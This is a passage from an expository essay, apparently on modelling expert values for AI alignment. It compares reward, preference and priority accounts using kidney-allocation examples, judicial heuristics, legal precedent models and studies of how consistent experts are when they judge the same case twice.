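5. That is impossible. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, but no such list can include every point on a continuous scale.

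The doctor's ranking is complete and transitive, which would guarantee a utility function if she had only finitely many options. Hospital records are finite, so a modeller can always fit a utility function to them. But the fitted exchange rate between hours of life and hours of waiting depends on how finely the hospital measures, so it would be a mistake to treat it as something the doctor believes. In 1960 the economist John Chipman proposed representing such preferences by an ordered list of utility functions, where the first function that gives two options different values determines which is preferred.

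### A steady rule with circular choices

Strict priority for life years would also be an odd way to allocate kidneys. Nobody can forecast life years to the week, so a doctor might sensibly ignore small differences. Suppose our doctor chooses the patient who would gain more life years if the difference is at least 3, and otherwise chooses whoever has waited longer. In the earlier example, P would gain 10 life years and has waited 1 year, R would gain 8 and has waited 3, and Q would gain 6 and has waited 5.

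| Pair | Gap in life years | What decides | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and R | 2 | Waiting | R |
| R and Q | 2 | Waiting | Q |
| P and Q | 4 | Life years | P |

She picks R over P, Q over R, and P over Q. She applies the same rule every time, so her repeat consistency is perfect, but her choices form a cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this type in the 1960s.

A Bradley–Terry model cannot predict these choices better than chance. It gives each patient one score, so the three differences in favour of her choices, R minus P, Q minus R and P minus Q, must add up to zero. If the first two differences are 1, the third has to be −2. The model then gives her actual answers probabilities of 73%, 73% and 12%, or about 6% for all three together. Equal scores give each answer a probability of 50%, or 12.5% for all three, and no other scores do better. Even if she judged every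 pair 100 times and always gave the same answer, the best fit would still be equal scores. A neural network that scores patients one at a time has the same problem.

Someone who holds the reward account would conclude that she values the three patients equally or chooses at random. Either way, the fitted model predicts she will repeat an answer only half the time, but she always does. A modeller can make the account fit her choices by including the rejected patient in the state description, so that giving the kidney to R earns a higher reward when the alternative is P than when it is Q. But a model with a separate number for each pair does little more than list her choices.

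On the preference account, she has a clear preference in each pair, but the three preferences don't form an ordering. She therefore has no utility function, and an exploiter could use her as a money pump. Supporters of the usual axioms would tell her to change at least one of the three choices, but they couldn't tell her which one from the choices alone.

Her choices look best under the priority account. Life years come first whenever the difference is large, and the same rule covers patients she has never seen. Suppose a fourth patient, S, would gain 12 life years and has only just joined the list. She would choose S over R, because a gap of 4 life years is large enough to decide, and P over S, because a gap of 2 is not and S is new to the list. We could not have predicted this from any set of scores fitted to her first three choices.

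But a rule can predict her choices well without being a good one. This rule covers only pairs, and one day she will have to choose among all three patients. If she compares two files and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. Starting with P and R, she picks R and then Q; starting with R and Q, she picks Q and then P; and starting with P and Q, she picks P and then R, so who gets the kidney would depend on which two files she compares first.

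She could instead shortlist everyone within 3 life years of the leading patient and choose whichever of them has waited longest. The shortlist is P and R, so R gets the kidney. But if P drops out, the shortlist becomes R and Q, and Q gets the kidney. R would lose it because a patient who wasn't going to get it had left.

She could also remove the circle altogether by sorting patients into fixed bands, such as 6 to 8 life years and 9 to 11, and ranking higher bands first and, within a band, longer waits first. P is then in the higher band and Q has waited longer than R, so the order is P, Q, R. Circles come from applying a threshold to the gap between two patients instead of to each patient separately, so priorities don't have to produce them. The drawback of bands is that patients expected to gain 8.9 and 9 life years would fall on opposite sides of a cutoff that has no medical meaning.

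### Magistrates, traffic judges and doctors

Psychologists have tested whether experts decide by such rules. Much of this work concerns fast and frugal heuristics, which are simple rules that use a few pieces of information and stop as soon as one of them settles the matter. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008) note that these heuristics have proved surprisingly accurate, often more so than the statistical formulas that Paul Meehl wanted to replace clinicians' judgement with. This accuracy might give experts good reason to use the heuristics, but it doesn't show that they do.

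The version that researchers have tried most on judges is the matching heuristic. It works like this for a yes/no decision, such as whether to refuse bail:

1. For each cue, such as whether the prosecution opposes bail, the researcher finds the "critical value", the one that goes with refusal.
2. The researcher ranks the cues by how often their critical value led to refusal in past cases.
3. For a new case, the heuristic checks the top cues in turn, up to a maximum number called *k*. As soon as one has its critical value, the prediction is refusal.
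4. If none of them does, the prediction is bail.

Psychologists call the rule non-compensatory because no cue later in the list can make up for a critical value. In a compensatory model, each cue adds or subtracts weight, so a good job, for example, can offset a bad record.

In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Dhami (2003) found that a simple heuristic predicted bail decisions in each of two courts better than a more complex model that reflected the principles of due process. The judges seemed to be "passing the buck", because they relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. If Dhami is right, the judges had a stable priority, but it was to follow other officials, which most people would not call a judicial value.

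The psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair because the heuristic had an extra adjustable parameter. The researcher chose *k*, the number of cues the heuristic used, by trying every possible number and keeping the best, whereas the weighted model always had to use all the cues.

Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared the models more fairly. They coded 639 closed cases from two judges in a large Israeli town and observed about 60 trials to learn what the judges commented on. Both judges declined to discuss how they decided. The researchers combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one measure of severity and used it to split the cases into two halves, so guessing would be right half the time. They then built each model on half the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. In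 one version of the comparison, the number of cues could vary in the weighted model too.

The heuristic's accuracy depends partly on how it chooses critical values. Suppose 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women receive severe sentences. Dhami's version would choose "male", because more men than women are punished severely. Leiser and Schatzberg also tested a version that compares rates, which would choose "female". Using rates raised accuracy from 57% to 61%. A well-built weighted model did significantly better than Dhami's version, but its slight lead over the rate-based version was not significant.

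So the researchers did not reproduce Dhami's result, nor a similar one that Smith and Gilhooly reported in 2006 for the treatment of depression. They did find it remarkable that the heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted model used between six and nine. This is some evidence that a few considerations have most of the influence on a decision. But both models were about 60% accurate and missed most of what separated severe from lenient sentences. The researchers had reduced every cue to two values and weighted the three kinds of punishment equally, which the judges presumably did not do. They also left out information such as the defence pleas.

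The heuristic is also closer to a weighted model than the debate suggests. It predicts severity if any of its *k* cues has the critical value, and leniency otherwise. Once the *k* cues are fixed, their order affects only how soon the search ends, not the decision. A weighted model that adds one point for each of those cues that has the critical value, and predicts severity at one point or more, gives the same answers. The weighted models in these studies could not take that form, because a fixed procedure set their weights and threshold. If the heuristic clearly outperformed them, that would show that judges rely on few considerations, but a score for each case could still describe their decisions.

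A formal model of priorities ranks first whatever best predicts the decisions, even if it is a factor that the judge would deny using and that nobody should want to copy. For Judge A, one of the traffic judges, the strongest predictor of a severe sentence was that the defendant was Arab and absent from court. The judge punished 89% of such defendants severely, compared with 49% of absent Jewish defendants and about 45% of defendants from either group who attended. There were fewer than 30 absent Arab defendants, and their offences may have differed from those of other defendants.

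### Edit first, then compare

Heuristics such as these have fixed forms, so a researcher has to guess the right one for each expert. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn the form from a person's choices. Their model has two stages. In the first, the person edits each feature of each option, for example by ignoring it, reducing "number of dependents" to "any or none", or letting each additional year count for less. In the second, the person compares the edited options. They might count the features that favour each option, decide by the most prominent feature that differs, or use a Bradley–Terry formula.

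The researchers derive this model from conditions on the probability that a person chooses one option over another:

- Complementarity: it makes no difference which option comes first, so the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over A add up to 1.
- Weak transitivity: a continuous formula gives the chance of A over C from the chance of A over B and the chance of B over C.
- Codomain span: for any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that produces exactly that probability. This is a technical condition.
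- Noninteractive compositionality: if two features of an option change, the effect of both changes together follows from the effect of each one alone.
- Conditionally interactive compositionality: the same holds, except that a few "context" features may alter how the person edits the others.

Cousins and colleagues prove that under complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span, the chance of choosing A over B is

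σ(h(A) − h(B)),

where h gives each option a score and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If noninteractive compositionality holds as well, h is a sum with one separately edited term per feature. If only the conditional version holds, the editing of each term can depend on the context features.

The paper calls these conditions weaker than the classical ones, and notes that weak transitivity alone does not assume a single underlying utility function. But together the three conditions give every option a score, and that scoring is a utility function. They also reduce the number of probabilities the modeller has to specify. Ten patients form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, and weak transitivity lets the modeller work out all 45 from nine of them, when otherwise each might have to be specified separately.

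Our doctor with the 3-year threshold breaks weak transitivity because she always picks Q over R and R over P, but never Q over P. Now take three patients who would gain 15, 10 and 5 life years. She always picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the first over the third. In both examples the first two choice probabilities are 1, but the third is 0 for P, Q and R and 1 for these patients, so no formula can calculate the third probability from the first two.

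Part of the proof shows that it means little to say someone's choices "can be written with numbers". If complementarity is the only condition and the options can be listed, any pattern of choices can be written as a function σ of the difference between two options' scores, as long as σ may both rise and fall. Suppose P scores 1, R scores 2 and Q scores 4. The difference is −1 for P against R, −2 for R against Q, and −3 for P against Q. We can then stipulate that the first patient in each pair loses at −1 and −2 but wins at −3. This reproduces the circle exactly, but the scores only identify the patients, whereas in a utility function a higher score has to count in an option's favour.

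The editing stage handles one patient at a time, so it can represent the doctor who sorts patients into bands but not the one who looks at the gap between two patients. The researchers ran into this limit in one of their own test cases. They simulated a decision-maker who gives one point to whichever patient would gain more life years, one to each patient with dependents, and one to each who has waited over six years, with some random noise added to the comparison. The last two points depend on one patient only, and the model recovered both thresholds well. The point for life years depends on both patients, so the model can only approximate it. The model still predicted 76% of this decision-maker's choices, compared with 74% for logistic regression (a standard weighted model) and 68% for a decision tree.

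The researchers also fitted the model to real choices from the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, separately for each of 15 participants in one study and 40 in the other. They used 70% of each person's answers for fitting and the rest for testing.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
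| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 90% | 78% | 77% |

On real people, the two-stage model was more accurate than logistic regression by one percentage point at most, while accuracy typically varied by five or six points around each average. The main argument for the model is therefore what it reveals about individuals. For one participant in Study One, it suggested that going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and that life years counted only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression did not capture either pattern but was almost as accurate for this person, at 76% compared with 78%. Cousins and colleagues have not yet checked with users whether the two-stage description is right.

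They also acknowledge that their conditions describe how a person would ideally decide, and that real people sometimes violate transitivity. A system built on these conditions may therefore match an idealised version of someone instead of the person who made the choices. That could be an improvement for a doctor who would be embarrassed to learn that her choices are circular. But a doctor who defends her threshold because she considers forecasts within three years of each other indistinguishable could reasonably object that the system departs from her judgment.

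### Priorities that grow case by case

Legal theorists have a model of priorities that needs no scores. John Horty, building on work by Grant Lamond, developed the reason model of precedent to explain how past decisions bind later courts. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, describes it using factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A case consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the court's reason, which must be one or more of the factors favouring the winning side.

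Each decision ranks the court's reason, and any reason that includes it, above every reason for the losing side that was present in the case. A body of cases is consistent if no two reasons are each ranked above the other. A new decision is permissible if adding it keeps the body of cases consistent.

Mullins illustrates the model with two disputes about animals on planes:

1. An airline stops a passenger from boarding with a pet crocodile, and he sues for discrimination. The animal is on a leash or in a cage, which favours him, but it is a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline. The court finds for the airline because of the risk. Risk now ranks above restraint.
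2. An airline stops a passenger from boarding with a dog. The dog is also restrained and also a risk, but it is her assistance animal. The court cannot find for her because the dog is restrained, since that would rank restraint above risk. It can find for her because she needs the dog for assistance, which was not true of the crocodile. Assistance now ranks above risk.

The two cases are consistent, and together they rank assistance above risk and risk above restraint. Suppose a third passenger arrives with an unrestrained assistance animal that poses a risk. If the court finds for the airline because of the risk alone, it ranks risk above assistance and contradicts the dog case. But it could find for the airline without contradiction by also relying on the lack of restraint as a new factor in the airline's favour.

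This ranking resembles an expert's priorities in ways that a utility function does not. It covers only reasons that have conflicted in a case, so it can have gaps, and each new conflict adds a little more to it. Yuan's EICM does not specify the step from conflicts to values, and this ranking is one way to do so.

It also leads to a different conclusion about the transplant doctor. Each of her choices counts as a case between the patient who would gain more life years and the patient who has waited longer. When she picks P over Q, she ranks a gap of 3 or more life years above a longer wait. When she picks R over P and Q over R, she ranks a longer wait above a smaller gap. Her priorities, from highest to lowest, are a large gap, a longer wait and a small gap. These don't conflict, so her choices are consistent by the standard of precedent, even though no utility function can represent them.

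However, that verdict depends on how we describe the factors. If the only factors are "would gain more life years" and "has waited longer", then choosing P over Q ranks life years above waiting, choosing R over P ranks waiting above life years, and she contradicts herself. She is consistent only because we built the threshold into the factors. Inventing new factors after every decision can make almost any judge look consistent, much as redescribing outcomes can make preferences look consistent.

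The standard is also loose because it forbids only a direct clash between two reasons. Suppose lack of cabin space is another factor for airlines. Four courts could rank restraint above lack of space, lack of space above assistance, assistance above risk, and risk above restraint. The cases would count as consistent because no two reasons are each ranked above the other, even though the priorities form a circle.

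Horty's other model, the result model, uses only the facts and outcomes of earlier cases, not the courts' reasons. Under this model, a court must find for a side if an earlier court did so on facts that were no more favourable to that side. In the dog case, the court could find for the passenger on any ground, because her need for assistance makes her case stronger than the crocodile owner's. Courts can break even this weaker rule. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a trade secrets example in which the plaintiff wins one case and the defendant wins another whose facts favour the plaintiff more. One precedent can then require a court to decide a third case for the plaintiff, while the other requires it to decide for the defendant.

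Mullins's main worry is that the reason model may be equivalent to the result model. Later courts sometimes reinterpret a precedent so that it depends on facts the original court never cited. For instance, a court could hold that the airline won the first case only because the animal was a reptile. Mullins shows that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model reduces to the result model, and the stated reasons no longer constrain anybody. He replies that reinterpreting a precedent is better seen as a restricted way of overruling it, and suggests further limits on when courts may do so. The same worry applies to a doctor who can always narrow her reasons for past decisions to suit a new case, because then only the decisions themselves constrain her.

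### Priorities as weights on rewards

Some AI researchers keep the mathematics of reward and use priorities to combine several rewards into one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* merges its separate measures of each value by treating them as reward functions and adding them up with weights. For *m* values, the total reward for an action *a* in state *s* is

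R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a).

Earlier researchers sometimes gave the agent an ordered list of values instead of weights. With weights, all the standard methods for learning and maximising a single reward still apply. Tests of the weighted approach used two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice in a road network based on Shanghai's, and involved no human experts.

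*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups. Its algorithm needs each person to judge which of two courses of action better promotes a particular value, such as safety, and which is better overall. The judgments about single values determine the reward functions, which everyone shares. The overall judgments determine the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The algorithm groups people with similar weights into clusters, and looks for a set of clusters that matches each person's judgments well without separating people who hardly differ.

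For the kidney patients, the two reward components could be life years and years waited. A doctor with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 scores P at 7, R at about 6.3 and Q at about 5.7. A colleague with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 scores them at 4.6, 5 and 5.4, which reverses the order. The two doctors agree on the facts and on what each value means, and differ only in their priorities. If the hospital then asks them to allocate beds instead of kidneys, a modeller can measure how far each allocation promotes the same values and keep each doctor's weights. This makes the idea of a stable priority precise and testable.

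The algorithm assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as a real example of such agreement. That seems reasonable for survival but much less so for independence, which one doctor may understand as living at home and another as making one's own decisions. The algorithm would have to fit a single meaning to both doctors, so part of their disagreement could wrongly appear as a difference in weights.

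Fixed weights also leave out several things that priority models can represent:

- **Strict order.** Any positive weight implies an exchange rate. With weights of 0.99 on life years and 0.01 on waiting, a patient who would gain 18 more days of life still loses to one who has waited five years longer. A doctor who puts life strictly first would not accept that.
- **Thresholds on gaps.** No set of scores can reproduce our doctor's three circular choices, so no set of weights can either.
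- **Balance.** Under fixed weights R can tie with P and Q but never beat both, whereas the shortlist rule gives R the kidney.
- **Context.** For the participant who seemed to count life years only for patients without dependents, a single weight would be too high for some patients and too low for others.

A modeller can deal with the last of these by letting the weights depend on the patient, but the rule for changing the weights has to stay fixed, as the values do in the EICM. For that participant, the rule would be something like "count life years only if nobody depends on the patient".

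## How consistent are individual experts, and what does each account make of their lapses?

Suppose a transplant doctor chooses P over Q for a kidney in March and Q over P in May, although neither patient's file has changed. Whether her values are modelled as a reward function, a preference ranking or a set of priorities, either one of her choices didn't follow from them or her values changed in between.

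Ordinary records rarely show how often an expert would judge the same case differently a second time, because real cases hardly ever come back unchanged. Uhl, a doctoral student quoted by the University of Cambridge, notes that no two criminal cases are identical, and that even advanced statistical models can't distinguish subtle differences between cases from noise. Researchers therefore have to show experts the same case twice.

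### The same case twice

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases twice, on tasks reasonably like their everyday work. The studies came mostly from medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management, and business. Some studies repeated the cases within the same session, and others did so days or months later. Reliability differed between areas and between short and long gaps. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, quote two averages from the review, 0.78 across all areas and 0.73 for medicine, where 1 means that the two sets of judgements match perfectly.

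Those figures still leave room for many changed decisions. Suppose a doctor's ratings follow a bell curve, and she treats the half of her patients whom she rates highest. With a reliability of 0.73, about 24% of her patients would get a different decision if she rated them again. Ashton concluded that knowledge of reliability, a basic property of human judgement, was "quite meager".

The largest recent study, *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026), covers pathologists learning to score lung tumours for PD-L1, a protein that helps determine which patients get the cancer drug pembrolizumab. It reports on courses from 2016 and 2017, including two-day courses that 301 pathologists attended. On the second day, they scored 15 of the first day's cases again under new labels. In 4,441 pairs of scores, the two scores fell on opposite sides of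 the 1% cutoff 4.1% of the time and on opposite sides of the 50% cutoff 8.6% of the time.

These rates could be higher or lower than in everyday practice. The organisers picked many cases near the cutoffs, where a small change in the score changes the result. But the pathologists had just been trained, had seen the same cases a day earlier, and needed to agree with their own first scores at least 85% of the time to earn the full certificate.

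Smaller studies give a wide range of results:

- In *Can we trust naked eye assessments of the capillary refill test*, staff watched films of a test that measures how many seconds colour takes to return to a child's skin after someone presses it. Three films came up twice without warning. The 15 doctors gave exactly the same number of seconds between 13% and 27% of the time, depending on the film. That is a strict standard, but 15 medical secretaries did about as well, at 13% to 33%.
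- In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability*, five raters decided twice whether to refer each of 40 real and simulated patients who might have a torn artery in the neck. The steadiest rater repeated 98% of the decisions and the least steady 75%. On kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, they scored 0.93 and 0.46.
- For *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 61 raters assessed the same interventions by German hospital pharmacists again after 14 days. Their reliability was 0.74 for clinical importance and somewhat lower, though above 0.60, for the economic and organisational effects.
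- In *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings*, two Ugandan pathologists examined 100 breast specimens twice, two weeks apart. Their kappas were 0.91 and 0.86 for the diagnosis, but only 0.40 and 0.20 for the grade of the cancer. They used glass slides the first time and digital images the second, so the change of format may explain some of the differences.

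The same expert can be consistent on one question and erratic on another. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, raters who judged the same AI answers again tended to be more consistent about whether an answer was concise than about whether it was factual. The scoring scale matters too. The 21 raters in *Paper to Pixels* scored patients' tests for neglect, a condition in which people ignore one side of space. On a second rating, the diagnosis stayed the same 99% of the time with one set of tests and 90% with another. The researchers suggest this is partly because the first set used scores of 0 or 1 for drawings, while the second used scores from 0 to 3.

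We can learn little about values from most of these lapses. If a pathologist's estimate of the share of stained cells changes from 48% on Monday to 52% on Tuesday, the patient's treatment may change even though the pathologist's values haven't. The kidney studies are more useful because they give participants each patient's features. Participants may still overlook a feature, but they don't have to estimate it.

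### Fitting a policy to an expert's judgements

Psychologists can also study an expert's consistency when no case is repeated, using the lens model, which dates back to Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. For example, Hillel Einhorn had three pathologists examine 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They rated nine features of each slide, known as cues, and the overall severity of the disease. He could then compare the cue ratings with the overall judgements and with how long the patients lived.

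The analysis has three steps:

1. The researcher regresses the expert's judgements on the cues. This means finding the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to her judgements. The weights describe her policy, and the correlation between the weighted sum and her actual judgements is called Rs.
2. He does the same for the outcome, such as months of survival. The correlation here is called Re, and shows how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome.
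3. He compares the two weighted sums with each other, and compares what each regression failed to explain.

In 1964 Ledyard Tucker put these quantities into one equation:

ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here *ra* is the expert's achievement, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes. *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is 1 if her weights match those that best predict the outcome. *C* is the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions. It is positive if she uses useful information that the weighted sums miss, such as a cue the researcher didn't record.

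Suppose an expert's weights are exactly right (G = 1) and she has no extra information (C = 0). If Re and Rs are both 0.8, her achievement is 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If she applied the same weights with perfect consistency, Rs would be 1 and her achievement would be 0.80. The 0.16 difference is due entirely to her inconsistency.

Researchers often call Rs "consistency", but it differs from repeat consistency. Suppose a doctor rates a child's case as 10 for urgency if the child has both a fever and a rash, and as 0 otherwise. She always follows this rule, so she always gives the same case the same rating. But a weighted sum can't reproduce a rule in which each sign matters only when the other is present. If the four combinations of signs are equally common, the best weighted sum gives −2.5 for neither sign, 2.5 for one and 7.5 for both. Her Rs is then only 0.82, which a researcher could mistake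 for unsteadiness.

### When a model of the judge beats the judge

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, which covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. Achievement averaged 0.55. The other quantities in Tucker's equation had these averages:

| | All tasks | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match of weights (G) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
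| Steadiness of linear policy (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Predictability of outcome (Re) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Use of other information (C) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The experts' achievement was no better than the novices', but the two groups mostly did different tasks, and the experts' outcomes were harder to predict. After adjusting for predictability and for C, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their policies more consistently than novices but were no better at matching the right weights.

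An Rs of 0.83 is probably close to the maximum possible. If an expert's judgements have a reliability of 0.78, as in Ashton's review, no rule based on the cases can correlate with them by more than the square root of 0.78, or 0.88, because no rule can predict what varies from one occasion to the next. Comparing the squares of the two correlations suggests that weighted sums account for almost nine-tenths of the repeatable variance in experts' judgements. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different experts and tasks, and researchers usually test the weights on the same judgements they used to fit them.

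Since unsteadiness lowers achievement, a researcher may do better by replacing the expert with the weighted sum fitted to her own judgements. Psychologists call this "bootstrapping". The model of the judge uses her weights, right or wrong, but applies them in the same way every time, so its achievement is G × Re. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data this averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves, and the model came out ahead on average in every type of task they compared. Its lead was larger when:

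- the outcome was more predictable and the judge less steady;
- C was small;
- the experimenter supplied the cues, instead of leaving the judge to find or assess them;
- the cues overlapped little with each other;
- the judge had little experience and no chance to learn the task.

Tucker's equation explains the first two of these. The model gains G × Re × (1 − Rs) by being consistent, and loses the term that contains C. In the example with G = 1 and both Re and Rs at 0.8, it gains 0.16 and loses 0.36 × C, so the expert beats her model only if C is above 0.44. If her Rs is 0.95, a C above 0.21 is enough. With the averages from the table, the model leads novices by 0.13 but experts by only 0.02. Multiplying averages is crude, but the result fits the finding that experience shrinks the model's lead.

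Some experts do beat their models. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* reports that models did worse by 0.05 than 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and by about 0.15 than ten clinicians estimating intelligence from inkblot tests. But models did better by 0.07 than nine nuclear medicine physicians assessing the probability of coronary artery disease. The doctor who looks for both fever and rash would beat her model too. If her rule were exactly right, her achievement would be 1 and the model's 0.82.

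Kaufmann and colleagues argue that earlier reviews underestimated bootstrapping because they didn't correct for problems such as measurement error. In their own review of 49 tasks, correction raised the model's average lead from 0.07 to 0.23, and in medicine from 0.01 to 0.36. However, the medical figure is the models' corrected score, 0.76, minus the doctors' uncorrected score, 0.40. The doctors' corrected score was 0.53, which would put the lead at 0.23.

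In these studies, the experts were trying to forecast an outcome such as survival, not to choose between goods. If the model of the judge beats a doctor, her weights predict survival better than her judgements do, but they don't necessarily describe what she cares about. Someone who holds the reward account may see the model as her true values with the mistakes removed, much like raising β, but the model's better forecasts don't establish that.

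### Slips and drift in the kidney study

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues does concern choices between goods. Its participants were lay people, not doctors, and on average they changed their answers to repeated pairs of patients 6–20% of the time. Of 1,410 recruits, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six of them came up twice in every session.

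The researchers measured each person's steadiness in two ways. One was how often the person gave his or her usual answer to the repeated pairs. The other was how far statistical models fitted to the person's answers in consecutive sessions agreed with each other. They then split the participants at the median on each measure:

| | Steady models | Unsteady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
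| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while those with unsteady answers kept using many. Those who were unsteady on both measures also changed how much weight they gave the features a good deal.

Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a neural network to each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points with GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. For the least steady group, predictions also got worse as time passed after training, for three of the four sessions used for training.

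Some of this drift is probably noise. Each model is fitted to only 60 answers about patients with eight features, so someone who slips often will produce different models in different sessions even if she never changes how she decides. That may be why the two measures of steadiness were closely related, with a correlation of 0.65. The measure of how far the features' importance shifted is a running total that can't go down, so its rise over the sessions means little by itself. Agreement between models also fell as the sessions got further apart, which is better evidence of real change because constant noise wouldn't cause it, but the correlation was only −0.12. Some people's priorities probably moved over the two weeks, though most people's can't have moved far.

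Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants who dropped features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should arguably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which kind of change occurred, even for people who made hundreds of them.

### What a changed answer can mean

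The three accounts differ on why a doctor might choose P one day and Q another. On the reward account, her reward function stayed the same and she made a mistake, which β allows for. On the preference account, a random utility model lets her utilities vary between occasions, so neither choice has to be a mistake. On the priority account, she may have applied fixed priorities inconsistently, for instance by forgetting to check the patients' life years, or her priorities may have changed.

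Researchers can't distinguish slips from varying utilities by repeating pairs, because both lead to the same formula for the chance of each choice. They could instead show the doctor her two conflicting answers. She should be able to say which one was a slip, if either was, but she may stand by both if her utilities vary. Her reply isn't conclusive, because she could also invent a reason when asked.

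Unsteady priorities produce a different pattern, as the example of our three kidney patients shows. The table gives the chance that the doctor's two answers to the same pair will differ in each of three cases. In the first, she scores patients by life years plus half the years waited, with Bradley–Terry noise. In the second, she follows her earlier rule, in which life years count only if the gap is at least 3, but forgets about them one time in ten. In the third, she scores patients with noise as in the first, but between two sessions she starts counting each year of waiting as 1.5 life years, which reverses her ranking.

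| | P and R | R and Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around fixed scores | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Fixed rule, life years sometimes forgotten | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Scores changed between the two answers | 61% | 61% | 79% |

If her scores are noisy, she changes her mind least about P and Q, whose scores are furthest apart. If she sometimes forgets the rule, she changes her mind only about P and Q, because waiting time decides the other two pairs whether or not she remembers the rule. If her priorities have changed, her answers differ much more often between sessions than within one, and her later answers favour the patient who has waited longer.

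So a researcher needs to repeat pairs both within and between sessions, using some pairs that differ by small amounts and some that differ by large ones. Giving the doctor many similar cases on the same day also helps. If she attaches more weight to waiting on some days than on others, all her answers on a given day will shift in the same direction, which independent slips won't cause.

In the kidney study, people changed their answers more often on pairs with similar fitted scores. This is consistent with noise around fixed scores, at least for the group as a whole. But the difficult pairs also involved more trade-offs, which gave people more features to overlook, so the pattern doesn't rule out unsteady priorities.

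Researchers can also check whether an expert's fitted weights are more stable than her individual answers. In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time*, 33 undergraduates rated 50 imaginary public utility plants twice, two weeks apart, and described their strategies. Their ratings, the predictions from a fitted model, and the predictions from their own descriptions were all stable to some degree. If an expert's answers vary while her weights remain stable, she is probably applying the same priorities inconsistently. If her weights move in one direction, that suggests her priorities are changing.

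Unless experts judge the same case twice, what looks like noise may be a consistent policy that the researcher has failed to describe. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) analysed how experts rated published research. As the researchers described the papers in more detail, they could attribute more of the apparent noise to patterns specific to particular experts. Their simplest description would have made some steady judgements look random. Repeating a case avoids this mistake, because an expert who follows a steady rule gives the same answer twice, however strange the rule is.

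### Does consistency show expertise?

Einhorn argued in the 1970s that experts should at least be reliable when they judge the same thing twice, and should agree with each other about how to measure and weigh the cues. These conditions are necessary for expertise but don't prove it. The first is too easy to meet on its own, since a doctor who gives every patient the same rating is perfectly reliable.

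The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index addresses this by measuring discrimination as well as consistency. It divides the variation in an expert's ratings across different cases by the variation in their ratings of the same case when it is repeated. Both are usually calculated as mean squares, the measures of variation used in analysis of variance. Suppose four doctors each rate three patients twice on a scale from 1 to 10.

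| Doctor | Mild case | Moderate case | Severe case | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 36 |
| Baker | 1, 4 | 4, 7 | 7, 10 | 4 |
| Cole | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| Diaz | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 36 |

Adams's ratings have a mean square of 18 between patients and 0.5 between repeats, which gives a score of 36 (18 divided by 0.5). Baker separates the patients equally well but is less consistent. Cole is as consistent as Adams but can't tell the patients apart. Diaz also scores 36, despite rating the sickest patient as the least ill.

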